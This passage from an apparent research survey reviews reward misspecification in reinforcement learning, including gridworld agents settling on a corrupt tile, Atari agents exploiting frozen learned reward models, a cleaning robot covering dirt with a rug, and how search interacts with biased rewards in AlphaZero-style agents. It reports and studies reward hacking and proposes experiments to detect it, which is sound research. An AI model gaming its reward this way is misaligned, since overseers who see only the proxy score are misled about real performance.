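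The same geometry suggests when to stop training. If a designer knows that the directions of the score and the true reward are at most 52 degrees apart, any step within 38 degrees of the score's direction must raise the true reward. The step along the edge is 72 degrees from the score's direction, so the designer would stop exactly at the peak. However, designers rarely know such an angle, and a neural network doesn't follow the steepest path, so in most experiments the only way to find the peak is to look at the true reward.

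### One corrupt tile

Everitt and colleagues tested their theory of corrupt rewards on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9 per step. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The agent could stay on any tile for any number of steps.

The experiment compared three kinds of agent. The Q-learning agent took the move it rated highest nine times in ten and a random move otherwise. The softmax agent chose moves at random but favoured those with higher estimated values. The quantilising agent from the theory section explored the whole grid, then picked a random tile whose observed reward was above its threshold and stayed there. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the average true reward.

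| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

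With four goal tiles, the Q-learning agent and the quantilising agents get almost the same observed reward, but the quantilising agents get over 70 times as much true reward. A designer who saw only the observed reward would have no reason to prefer them. The softmax agent also acts randomly, but it randomises individual moves and still spends most of its time on the corrupt tile.

The quantilising agent's averages obscure how much the outcome of each run depends on chance. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the average of 0.765 and standard deviation of 0.32 would be expected if about 85 in 100 runs settled on a goal tile and the rest stayed on the corrupt tile permanently.

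The results with one goal tile don't fit the agent's definition. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt tile, so the threshold should make no difference. Picking one of the two at random should give an average true reward of 0.45, but the published averages are 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049. With 100 runs each, chance can't explain such large gaps, so the program probably did something slightly different from the definition. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to the expected 0.60 and 0.72.

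In most games an agent can't earn reward by standing still, so it would have to choose among whole policies. Picking at random from the high-scoring ones isn't enough, because they may all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version of the agent, which chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states and favours those that get it from many states. This agent has to estimate the value of every possible policy, which they consider impractical. They speculate that the idea would suit the boat race, where an agent that accepted a score about 20 per cent lower could choose from many policies that win.

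### Learned rewards in Atari

Everitt and colleagues put the error into their gridworld deliberately. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied errors that arise when a network learns the reward. A labeller compares two clips of play, each less than two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The reward model then learns to predict these choices with the formula

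P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. If the first sum is higher by 1, the model expects the labeller to choose the first clip 73 per cent of the time. The agent starts by imitating human demonstrations and then trains on the predicted reward, while the experimenter records the game score as the true reward.

In most runs a program replaced the human labeller and chose clips by their game score, with an added penalty for the end of an episode in every game except Pong. This makes poor results easier to diagnose. With human labels, an agent may score badly because the model doesn't fit the labels, the agent fails to maximise the predicted reward, the labeller makes mistakes, or the labeller wants something other than points. Using the program largely rules out the last two causes. Agents trained on human labels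 did clearly worse than those trained on the program's labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised the character's death, which costs no points. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped it in pointless repetition.

The predicted reward and the game score diverged most clearly in an additional test, in which Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents that had trained alongside a changing model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, although the published curves show only one run per game.

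A frozen reward model has learned only from the situations that earlier agents reached, so a new agent can find others that the model overrates. If labelling continues during training, the labeller sees the new behaviour once it becomes common and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. With continued labelling, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the score later recovered.

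The proxy curve is harder to read when labelling continues during training, because the reward model changes and the program rescales the model's output every 100,000 steps. Predicted rewards from the start and end of training are therefore not comparable. An experimenter can save games from each stage and score them all with the final model.

### Reward for being close to success

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. With the frozen reward model, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain this as a confusion between a state's reward and its value. The top of the ladder earns no points, but it has a high value because points are likely to follow. If the reward model rewards that value directly, the agent can collect the reward again at every step, but it can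 finish the level only once.

They show how much damage this can do in a task with three states. The agent waits in a common state and moves to an intermediate state with probability ε per step. There it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of *M* and sends it back to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 20, moving on every time gives an average reward of 0.01 × (20 − 1)/1.02, or about 0.19 per step.

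Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Under this model, moving on every time earns 0.01 × (20 + 1)/1.02, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent trained on this reward stays there forever and loses 1 per step in true reward, the worst possible result, even though the model is right about the other two states.

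Marklund and colleagues define a general mixture of reward and value, (1 − β)r + βV, where *r* is the true reward, *V* is the value under the best policy and β is the degree of confusion. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck in this way if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit. Potential-based shaping also uses values, but it rewards only the change in value from one state to the next, so an agent can't accumulate reward by standing on the ladder.

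This error can arise even when people judge the clips correctly. Someone comparing two clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but in the formula above, the preference depends only on rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when clips are a single step long, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value function.

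This account may not explain the agent on the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues froze the best of several runs, and their main comparison had only one run per game with human labels, so the frozen models probably learned from the program's labels. Comparing scores doesn't take expected future rewards into account. But the program labels whole clips, and if the top of the ladder always appears shortly before the key, the reward model can assign the reward to either one. In some runs the program also labelled every demonstration clip as better than the agent's early play, regardless of score, which rewards anything the demonstrator did. Marklund and colleagues ran no new game experiments to decide between these explanations. One could train reward models on human labels and on score labels for the same clips to test whether only the human labels produce a reward for the ladder.

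Private Eye seems to involve two errors. The agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. This is a useful position, so the ladder explanation fits. Sometimes the agent also jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model rewarded nearly catching the suspect, which they treat as a separate problem. A near miss looks like success even when it brings the agent no closer to succeeding. To separate the errors, an experimenter could show the reward model one set of frames with useful positions that look nothing like a catch, and another with near misses that leave the agent no better off.

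### When stronger agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether a more capable agent does more damage with the same faulty reward. They built nine proxies in four simulations. The only video game among the simulations is River Raid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. Some proxies include the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Others measure a different quantity, such as speed instead of journey time, or measure the right quantity in only part of the simulation. The last two columns show how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

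| Simulation | Proxy | True reward falls? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed only near the merging point | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 policy | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Covid-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
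| River Raid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In the traffic simulation with the speed proxy, small networks learned to let a car join the motorway while slowing the others only slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but also the average journey time.

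The large networks had switched to a different strategy, so the results from smaller ones gave little warning. In the Covid-19 task, larger networks also changed strategy. They tightened restrictions before infections became visible, which kept both illness and restrictions low on average but would have been unpopular. In insulin dosing, the decline was gradual. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than was saved by avoiding hospital visits.

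Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than increasing network size. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy about the same and lowered the true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the Covid-19 agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. These results are weaker evidence that more capable agents exploit their reward, because the proxy didn't rise.

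The River Raid experiment varied the training time. The true reward favoured staying alive and flying smoothly, while the proxy penalised jerky flight too little. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. The table lists the proxy for jerky movement as harmless because it compares network sizes, not training times. A proxy that is harmless with larger networks can evidently still fail with longer training.

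The proxy that penalised shooting had the opposite result on average. It rewarded the plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. They collected a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting, even though they never flew anywhere, which is a reason to watch individual agents as well as plot averages.

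A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards gave little protection against a fall in the true reward. Pan and colleagues played 30 episodes with each policy they checked and found a strong positive correlation in most cases, including cases where the true reward fell. The correlation was negative only for the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed. As the theory section explained, a correlation measured on one policy's episodes may no longer hold when training replaces that policy with another.

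The exact locations of the drops are less certain. Pan and colleagues published 10 to 23 policies per proxy from their traffic and Covid-19 experiments, spread over different network sizes, which suggests only a few runs at each size. If each run has some chance of discovering the exploit, a few lucky or unlucky runs can look like a threshold. Several runs on either side of the drop would settle this, and training agents of the same sizes on the true reward would show how much of the decline the proxy causes. The main traffic failure seems robust, since Laidlaw and colleagues later found the same blocked slip roads in their own experiments.

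Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the failures without the true reward. They measured how far an unknown policy's choices differed from those of a trusted one, then tested how often a harmful policy differed more than an acceptable one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. One method was right 88.9 per cent of the time in one traffic task but only 45.2 per cent in the Covid-19 task. Another was right 88.1 per cent of the time in the Covid-19 task and 57.1 per cent in a different traffic task. With results this inconsistent, unusual behaviour is evidently a poor substitute for the true reward.

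### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a 25-tile gridworld where a robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts tiles that don't look dirty, up to 24, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Before any training, Osei tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while the policy that delivered it scored 23.9 and 3.6. These scores show that the task is feasible and that the proxy barely distinguishes cleaning from hiding.

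The agent trained on the proxy scored 23 on it and never delivered any dirt in its final test. Its true reward stayed near zero throughout training, so there was no decline to observe. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. This second agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but it made two deliveries and covered no dirt.

This penalty measures the error exactly. Every piece of dirt that disappears from view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands at the end, so

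proxy gain = deliveries + penalised events.

If a program ended the episode after at most *K* penalised events, the true reward could be at most *K* below the proxy gain. A designer can easily write such a bound for a gridworld where they know every way to cheat, but doing so is much harder for a game with unknown bugs.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Osei also added demonstrations of honest cleaning as part of the remedy. In an earlier version, when new experience overwrote the demonstrations, the true reward fell back towards that of the agent without a penalty, so the demonstrations seem to account for much of the improvement. Both agents used one fixed layout, and the figures come from one final test of each. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a final score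 of 23 means three pieces of dirt had disappeared, while the published breakdown accounts for two.

### Camping in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game where the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to build agents for it. Winning is so rare that it provides almost no training signal, so developers commonly train agents on the game score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in the competition learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of heading for the amulet.

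Dharna and colleagues attribute the camping to the score, but it may also be sensible for a weak player. Deeper levels are more dangerous, and an agent that can't survive there might stay near the surface even if it were rewarded only for progress. Without a matched agent trained on another reward, there is no way to tell how much of the camping comes from the score and how much from a lack of skill. The true reward can't distinguish the two either, because it is practically zero for every agent. Striking cases also don't show how common such failures are, since developers have little reason to write about proxies that worked.

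Some other cases are more informative. In a StarCraft II benchmark, agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back. The agents let enemies recover and then attacked them again, even when they could have killed them, so the agents' weakness is an unlikely explanation. An agent for the game Pokémon Red, which earned reward for seeing new screens, got stuck watching animated water and flowers. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This is only one comparison, but the developer changed a single reward setting and the behaviour changed with it.

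A similar test for NetHack would train several agents on the full score and several on the score without points for killing monsters on the early levels, with equal training for both groups. The experimenter would also record the depth each agent reached, since wins are too rare to compare. If the agents trained without those points went deeper and survived there, the score would have caused the camping. If they went deeper and died at once, or camped anyway, the original agents probably lacked the skill to go further.

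## Separating the reward's influence from search and training

An agent that stays on the early levels of NetHack may have learned to do so from a bad reward, or it may be too weak to go deeper. In AlphaZero-type agents, the search may also be the cause, because moves come from both a search and a network. More search or more training can hide the faults of a biased network or make them worse. To isolate the effect of the reward, an experimenter has to vary the reward, the search budget and the amount of training separately.

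### The crossed experiment

The experiment has four factors: the reward source, the search budget in training, the search budget in play, and the checkpoint, which is a copy of the network saved partway through training. A *crossed* design tests every combination. Two rewards and two training budgets, with ten seeds for each pair, require 40 training runs. Saving five checkpoints from each run and playing each one at four search budgets gives 800 agents to rate, with no further training. One of the four play budgets should be zero, so that the agent plays the move its policy gives the highest probability, without searching.

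The Elo ratings in this example are invented. The clean agent learned from the true reward and the biased agent from a biased one.

| | Little search in play | Much search in play | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean agent | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| Biased agent | 900 | 1,400 | 500 |
| Gap | 100 | 400 | 300 |

The bias makes the agent 100 points weaker with little search and 400 points weaker with much search. The 300-point difference is the *interaction* between reward and search. An experimenter who tested both agents at a single search budget would find only one of these gaps and could not tell how much it depended on search. If the gain from search varies between networks with a standard deviation of 60 points, testing ten networks per reward gives the interaction a standard error of about 27 points.

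The scale used to measure the gap between the agents also matters. Against a fixed opponent rated 1,000, the clean agent would win 50 per cent of games with little search and 99 per cent with a lot, while the biased agent would win 36 and 91 per cent. The gap falls from 14 percentage points to 8 only because the clean agent has almost no games left to win, not because search has reduced the harm. Against a weak opponent, this can happen with quite small search budgets. In *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022), a Connect Four agent that had trained without search won over 80 per cent of its games with 50 to 100 search iterations and nearly all of them with 500. Direct matches between the clean and biased agents avoid the problem. At the ratings above, the clean agent would win 64 per cent of these matches with little search and 91 per cent with a lot.

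A gap that appears without search must come from the policy, since the policy alone chooses the moves. If the gap appears only with search, the value function or the scoring of finished games is a more likely source. If the gap closes at later checkpoints, the bias probably slowed learning without changing what the agent eventually learned.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) uses a similar grid to study planning under changing information. It tests four families of policies without search and at three search budgets, with ten training seeds per combination and 200 episodes per seed. It uses the same networks and test cases at every budget. Two of the families gained substantially from the smallest budget, 576 simulated steps per decision, but did not consistently gain more from two or four times as many steps. Comparing only the two largest budgets would have suggested that search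 hardly mattered.

That study does not vary the reward's bias. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to vary both the reward's bias and the search budget. The closest is Boeckx and Neyt's Othello work, where the advantage from shaping shrank as the search budget grew. The score-trained Leela Zero network also played a human at two search budgets, but no network trained on wins played him under the same conditions. Separating the effects of bias and search therefore requires combining theory with experiments that vary one of them at a time.

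### When search shrinks a bias and when it enlarges it

Search can correct a biased value function if it reaches finished games and scores them by the true rules. Suppose move A is better than move B by 0.1, but the value network overrates every unfinished position after B by 0.3. If no simulations reach the end of the game, B looks better by 0.2. If half of the simulations after B reach the end, the average error falls to 0.15 and B still looks better by 0.05. Once more than two-thirds of them reach the end, the error is below 0.1 and A looks better. In a chess endgame this may take few simulations, but from the opening, 800 simulations reach almost no finished games.

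If finished games are also scored with the biased reward, search cannot correct the error. More search can even increase the harm, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes led the agent to the right move. Suppose the reward now overrates B by 0.3, so that an accurate search would favour B by 0.2. A larger search budget reduces the random error, which follows a bell curve in this example, in the comparison between the moves.

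| Standard deviation of random error | Clean agent picks A | Biased agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 2% |

The biased agent gets steadily better at maximising its own reward and almost stops playing the right move. In the heap game with a bonus of 3 for taking two counters, a complete search also recommends the losing move whenever four counters remain.

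With discounting, deeper search reduces the effect of errors in the leaf value but accumulates more reward error along the way. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) proves a bound on planning error that includes a limited reward error at each step and a leaf value discounted by γᴴ, where *H* is the search depth. With a discount of 0.95, a leaf error of 0.5 contributes 0.39 at depth 5 and 0.18 at depth 20. A reward error of 0.02 per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 0.09 at depth 5 and 0.26 at depth 20. AlphaZero's board games have no discount, so depth alone does not reduce a leaf error there.

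An experimenter can test which of these situations applies by running the biased agent with two versions of its search. One scores finished games by the true rules and the other by the training reward, and both use the same network and search budget. If the agent plays better with true scoring and the improvement grows as both budgets increase, some of the bias came from how the search scored finished games. If the two versions play equally well even where many simulations reach the end of the game, the bias probably has another source.

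### Deeper search can also hurt a clean agent

More search does not always improve play, even when the reward is accurate, though most researchers in the early 1980s believed that searching deeper would lead to better moves. Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* describes an infinite class of games in which deeper minimax search does not lead to better moves, and Nau (1983) notes that this happens for a wide range of evaluation functions. Minimax assumes that each player always chooses the move with the best backed-up value for that player.

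A small example shows how this *lookahead pathology* can arise. Suppose every position has two moves, every winning position has exactly one winning move, and the evaluation has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong about whether each position is a win or a loss. An agent that directly evaluates the two positions it can move to, and chooses at random when the evaluations match, picks the winning move 90 per cent of the time.

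If it instead searches one move deeper, it has to confirm that both of the opponent's replies to the winning move lose, and it gets both evaluations right only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. It recognises the losing move slightly more often than before, 91 per cent of the time, but its overall accuracy falls to 86 per cent. Accuracy falls further, to 83, 77 and 73 per cent, when it searches two, three and four moves deeper.

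Real games rarely show this pathology. According to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model*, one explanation is that neighbouring positions have similar values, so their evaluations are not independent. Another is that some lines end early and provide reliable values. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that the pathology disappears if the probability that a position ends the game exceeds a threshold. The same mechanism lets search correct a biased value function. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied which combinations of factors matter most in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, and found the pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

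Minimax can also turn random errors into systematic ones. In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied this in the chess endgame of king and rook against king, and argued that the resulting bias had hidden minimax's benefits in earlier work. The highest of several noisy evaluations tends to be an overestimate, and more so when there are more moves to pick from (see the theory section). A search can therefore favour positions with many options even if nobody rewarded mobility. Attributing such a preference to the reward would require a comparison with a clean agent at the same search budget.

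Monte Carlo search averages values instead of taking the best one, but it has a similar problem. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built artificial games in which they could set the *critical rate*, the probability that an alternative to the designated best move turns a won position into a lost one. At a rate of 1, only the best move keeps the win. They also used the engine Stockfish to estimate the rate in chess, and it was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled.

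For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, ran UCT (a form of Monte Carlo search without a learned policy) for between 10 and 100,000 iterations, and counted how often it chose a winning move. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse for every number of moves per position, evaluation method and exploration setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

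This is because averages in these games lose information with depth. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of positions won for the agent differs by 100 percentage points between the right and wrong moves immediately after they are played. The difference halves with each further level, to 50 points, then 25. Averaged over all positions in ten complete levels, it is only about 1 point, even if every evaluation is correct. A reward bias that raises every value after the wrong move by the equivalent of 2 points would not fade with depth, so it would reverse the choice.

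Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the pathology must occur at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is large enough. For 800 simulations, their formula requires a constant above 6,000, far above normal values, but the pathology often appeared at much lower settings in their experiments. They recommend plotting decision quality against search budget before deploying such a program. For a biased agent, the plot also needs a clean agent's curve for comparison. If both agents lose 100 Elo points when the budget increases, the search is causing the loss and there is no interaction with the reward.

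### A misleading reward near the root

A reward can also mislead the search by appearing too early. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) prove that one misleading reward near the root can greatly delay an AlphaZero-type search. In their example, every position has two moves. Choosing the first move from the root earns a reward α between 0 and 1. The best outcome, worth 1, lies at depth *d* somewhere beyond the second move, and every other reward is 0.

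They use AlphaZero's selection formula with equal priors and an exploration constant of 2, which makes the prior and the constant cancel out. The first move's score is always at least α. Until the search finds the best outcome, the second move's average value is 0, so its score consists of the exploration term alone. The search can choose it only if

√N / (n + 1) ≥ α,

where *N* is the total number of simulations so far and *n* is the number that have gone through the second move. Rearranging gives N ≥ α²(n + 1)², so visits to the second move grow only with the square root of the budget. With α = 0.5, it gets at most about 56 of the first 800 simulations and about 565 of the first 80,000.

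The search must examine every shallower position beyond the second move before it finds the best outcome, which takes at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ visits. It therefore needs at least (α · 2ᵈ⁻¹)² simulations. At depth 11 and α = 0.5, this is 512², or about 262,000. A breadth-first search, which examines all positions level by level, would need at most 4,096.

A sequence of misleading rewards can be much worse. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* considers a chain of decisions in which the agent can stop at any point for a moderate reward or continue to the end for the full reward of 1. The reward for stopping decreases with each step, so the right path looks worse and worse until the last move. With a modified exploration term, the time UCT needs to find the end grows at least double-exponentially with the depth *D*, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ᴰ. This is 256 at a depth of three and over four billion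 at a depth of five. With UCT's usual logarithmic term, the lower bound grows even faster, as *D* − 1 nested exponentials. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) proves a lower bound for AlphaZero's selection rule in the same kind of chain, again with equal priors.

Orseau and colleagues caution that their examples are illustrative and do not show that their search method is better in general, particularly in games with an opponent. A trained network also provides more information than equal priors and zero values. If it gives the second move a prior of 0.9, that move can get about 100 of the 800 simulations. But the policy learns from the search's visit counts, so a misleading reward during training may reduce the prior instead. With a prior of 0.05, the second move would get about six simulations.

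The search budget used in training therefore also matters. An experimenter could train agents with a misleading bonus at several search budgets and record the prior probability each assigns to the correct move. Keeping the bonus in training but removing it from the search during play would then show how much of the problem remains in the network. If the agent recovers immediately, the search caused most of the harm. If it needs many more simulations to find the correct move than an agent trained without the bonus, its policy has learned to avoid that move.

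The scale of the reward can cause a similar delay even when no move is misleading. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) notes that reward shaping can compress the differences between rewards, so that the exploration term dominates and the search builds a wide, shallow tree. The score-trained Leela Zero may have had this problem because its rewards for narrow wins were tiny. The exploration constant therefore needs to be tuned separately for each reward, or both rewards need to be rescaled to the same range.

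### How much search the network has already absorbed

Switching off the search during play does not undo its influence on training. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured this influence with variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the puzzle game Sokoban and 9×9 Go. MuZero uses search to provide targets for the policy to copy, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves in play. The study introduced these uses separately, with ten seeds per task. In the table, 0 is the strength of an untrained policy and 100 is that of the full program.

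| Use of the full search | Median strength |
|---|---|
| None, with one-step lookahead for the targets | 46.7 |
| Policy targets only | 68.5 |
| Moves in training only | 66.7 |
| Policy targets and moves in training | 90.3 |
| Policy targets, moves in training and moves in play | 100 |

Most of the benefit of training with search remained when the agent played without it, although Go and a control task called Acrobot depended much more on search during play. A biased reward could affect training in the same ways search does, by distorting the policy targets or by leading the agent into different training games, which changes what it learns about. To separate these effects, an experimenter could let a biased search choose the training moves while an unbiased search provides the targets, and then reverse the two. The experiment should also control for bias in the value targets, since in MuZero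 they contain both observed rewards and search values.

Hamrick and colleagues also gave their trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, where most had trained with 50 or fewer. The median reward at 625 was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, possibly because errors in MuZero's learned model of the game accumulate. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, Ms. Pac-Man scores more than doubled, but the median gain across the tasks was only about 2 points. (The simulator also reveals hidden information, such as when a ghost will stop being edible.)

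In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. Even with the simulator, this agent performed much worse than the policy alone. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value function makes larger errors after moves that the policy rarely chooses. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids those moves, so good results can hide serious value errors. A value function trained on a biased reward might therefore do little damage until someone changes the policy or the search.

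Raising the training budget brings another complication. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) calculates the computing cost of self-play as

C = S · T · F · D,

where *S* is the number of training steps, *T* the number of simulations per move, *F* the cost of one network evaluation and *D* the number of new positions collected per step. Doubling *T* doubles the cost if everything else stays the same. If the total cost has to stay the same, the agent with more search gets half as many training steps. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) found that with a fixed total time, an intermediate number of simulations per step led to the best results on several control tasks. A fixed number of steps is better for isolating the effect of search on a biased reward, while a fixed cost answers the practical question of which setting a designer should choose.

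*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex by testing saved networks with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in compute during play. If a biased agent needs 15 times as much search as an unbiased one to play equally well, the bias has about the same effect as a tenfold reduction in training compute. A fourfold difference in search would correspond to about a threefold reduction.

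This conversion assumes that a bias acts like a lack of training. To test this in the invented example, the experimenter would look for an earlier checkpoint of the clean agent that is also rated 900 with little search. If its rating rises to 1,400 with much search, as the biased agent's does, insufficient training could explain the whole pattern. If it rises to 1,700, the biased agent gains 300 points less from search than an equally weak clean agent, and a lack of training is unlikely to explain the difference.

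### Swapping policy and value networks

The best template for locating a bias inside an agent is *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which examines how training makes agents stronger. It uses AlphaZero-type agents trained on a version of four-in-a-row that psychologists use to study human planning. The study covers 13 networks and 497 agents, with four search budgets. It measures the quality of each agent's policy, the quality of its value function and how far ahead the agent searches, to determine how much each of the three contributes to playing strength.

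The study uses *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into the part that passes through a measured intermediate variable and the part that does not. Suppose a biased reward lowers the accuracy of the value function by 20 percentage points and reduces the agent's strength by 400 Elo points. Among agents trained on the same reward, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 Elo points. Then 20 × 10 = 200 Elo points of the reduction pass through value accuracy, and the other 200 come from elsewhere, perhaps from the policy. Accuracy must be measured against the true reward, because a value function trained on a biased reward may predict that reward perfectly.

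Zheng and colleagues found that value quality and planning depth both increased with training and contributed to strength, but that policy quality contributed most. As the policy concentrated on fewer moves, the search looked further ahead. Planning depth mattered less late in training. A biased reward could plausibly deepen the search in the same way, by training a policy that confidently prefers the wrong moves and so directs the search down the wrong lines. An evaluator who measured only depth would then mistake this harm for an improvement.

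Mediation analysis can mislead if an unmeasured variable affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. For example, luckier training games may have improved both the value function and the policy in some networks, in which case the analysis would overestimate the value function's effect. Zheng and colleagues therefore also swapped policy and value networks between checkpoints. If a late value network makes an early agent stronger while the policy and search stay the same, the value network must have caused the improvement.

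The same swaps between a clean and a biased agent would show where a bias lies. AlphaZero's policy and value outputs share most of one network, so an experimenter must run both complete networks on each position, then take the move probabilities from one and the value from the other. Boige and colleagues did something similar in Othello and 9×9 Go. They tested the usefulness of a value function learned without search by using it in the search of MiniZero, an AlphaZero-type program.

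These ratings for four combinations at a large search budget are again invented:

| | Clean value network | Biased value network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy network | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Biased policy network | 1,750 | 1,400 |

Replacing only the value network causes a loss of 300 points, while replacing only the policy causes a loss of 50. Replacing both causes a loss of 400, which is 50 more than the sum of the separate losses. Most of the harm in this example comes from the value network. The result could be different at a small budget, because a search with few simulations seldom changes the policy's choice of move. Evaluators should therefore repeat all the swaps at each playing budget, and ideally at each checkpoint. If a bias appears in the value network early and in the policy later, that would fit AlphaZero's training cycle, in which the policy is trained to match a search that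 relies on the value network.

A swap can also weaken the agent because the two networks did not train together. The breadth-first search results suggest that a policy from another run may lead the search to positions where the value network is unreliable. The experimenter can measure this effect by combining the policy of one clean seed with the value network of another. If this swap loses 40 points on average, only about 260 of the 300 points in the example come from the biased value. Swaps between two biased seeds give a similar check. The two value networks' outputs also need to be on the same scale, and the comparison should fix the number of simulations, since running two networks takes longer than running one.

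Playing strength may not reflect all the differences between agents. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports that an agent that played four-in-a-row well failed 93 per cent of puzzles. Adding a value function based on human play to the agent's policy and value outputs improved puzzle accuracy by 15 per cent. An experimenter who swaps networks should test the combinations on positions with known solutions as well as in matches, because a bias may affect positions that rarely decide games between similar agents.

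### Value errors without a biased reward

A clean agent can have serious value errors that persist even with a large search budget. The best-known case is KataGo's weakness against the trained adversary described earlier. In the main attack, the adversary lets KataGo form a large circular group around some of the adversary's stones, then captures that group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until it is too late to save the group. The small score term in its reward can't explain this mistake, because losing the group costs KataGo points as well as the game.

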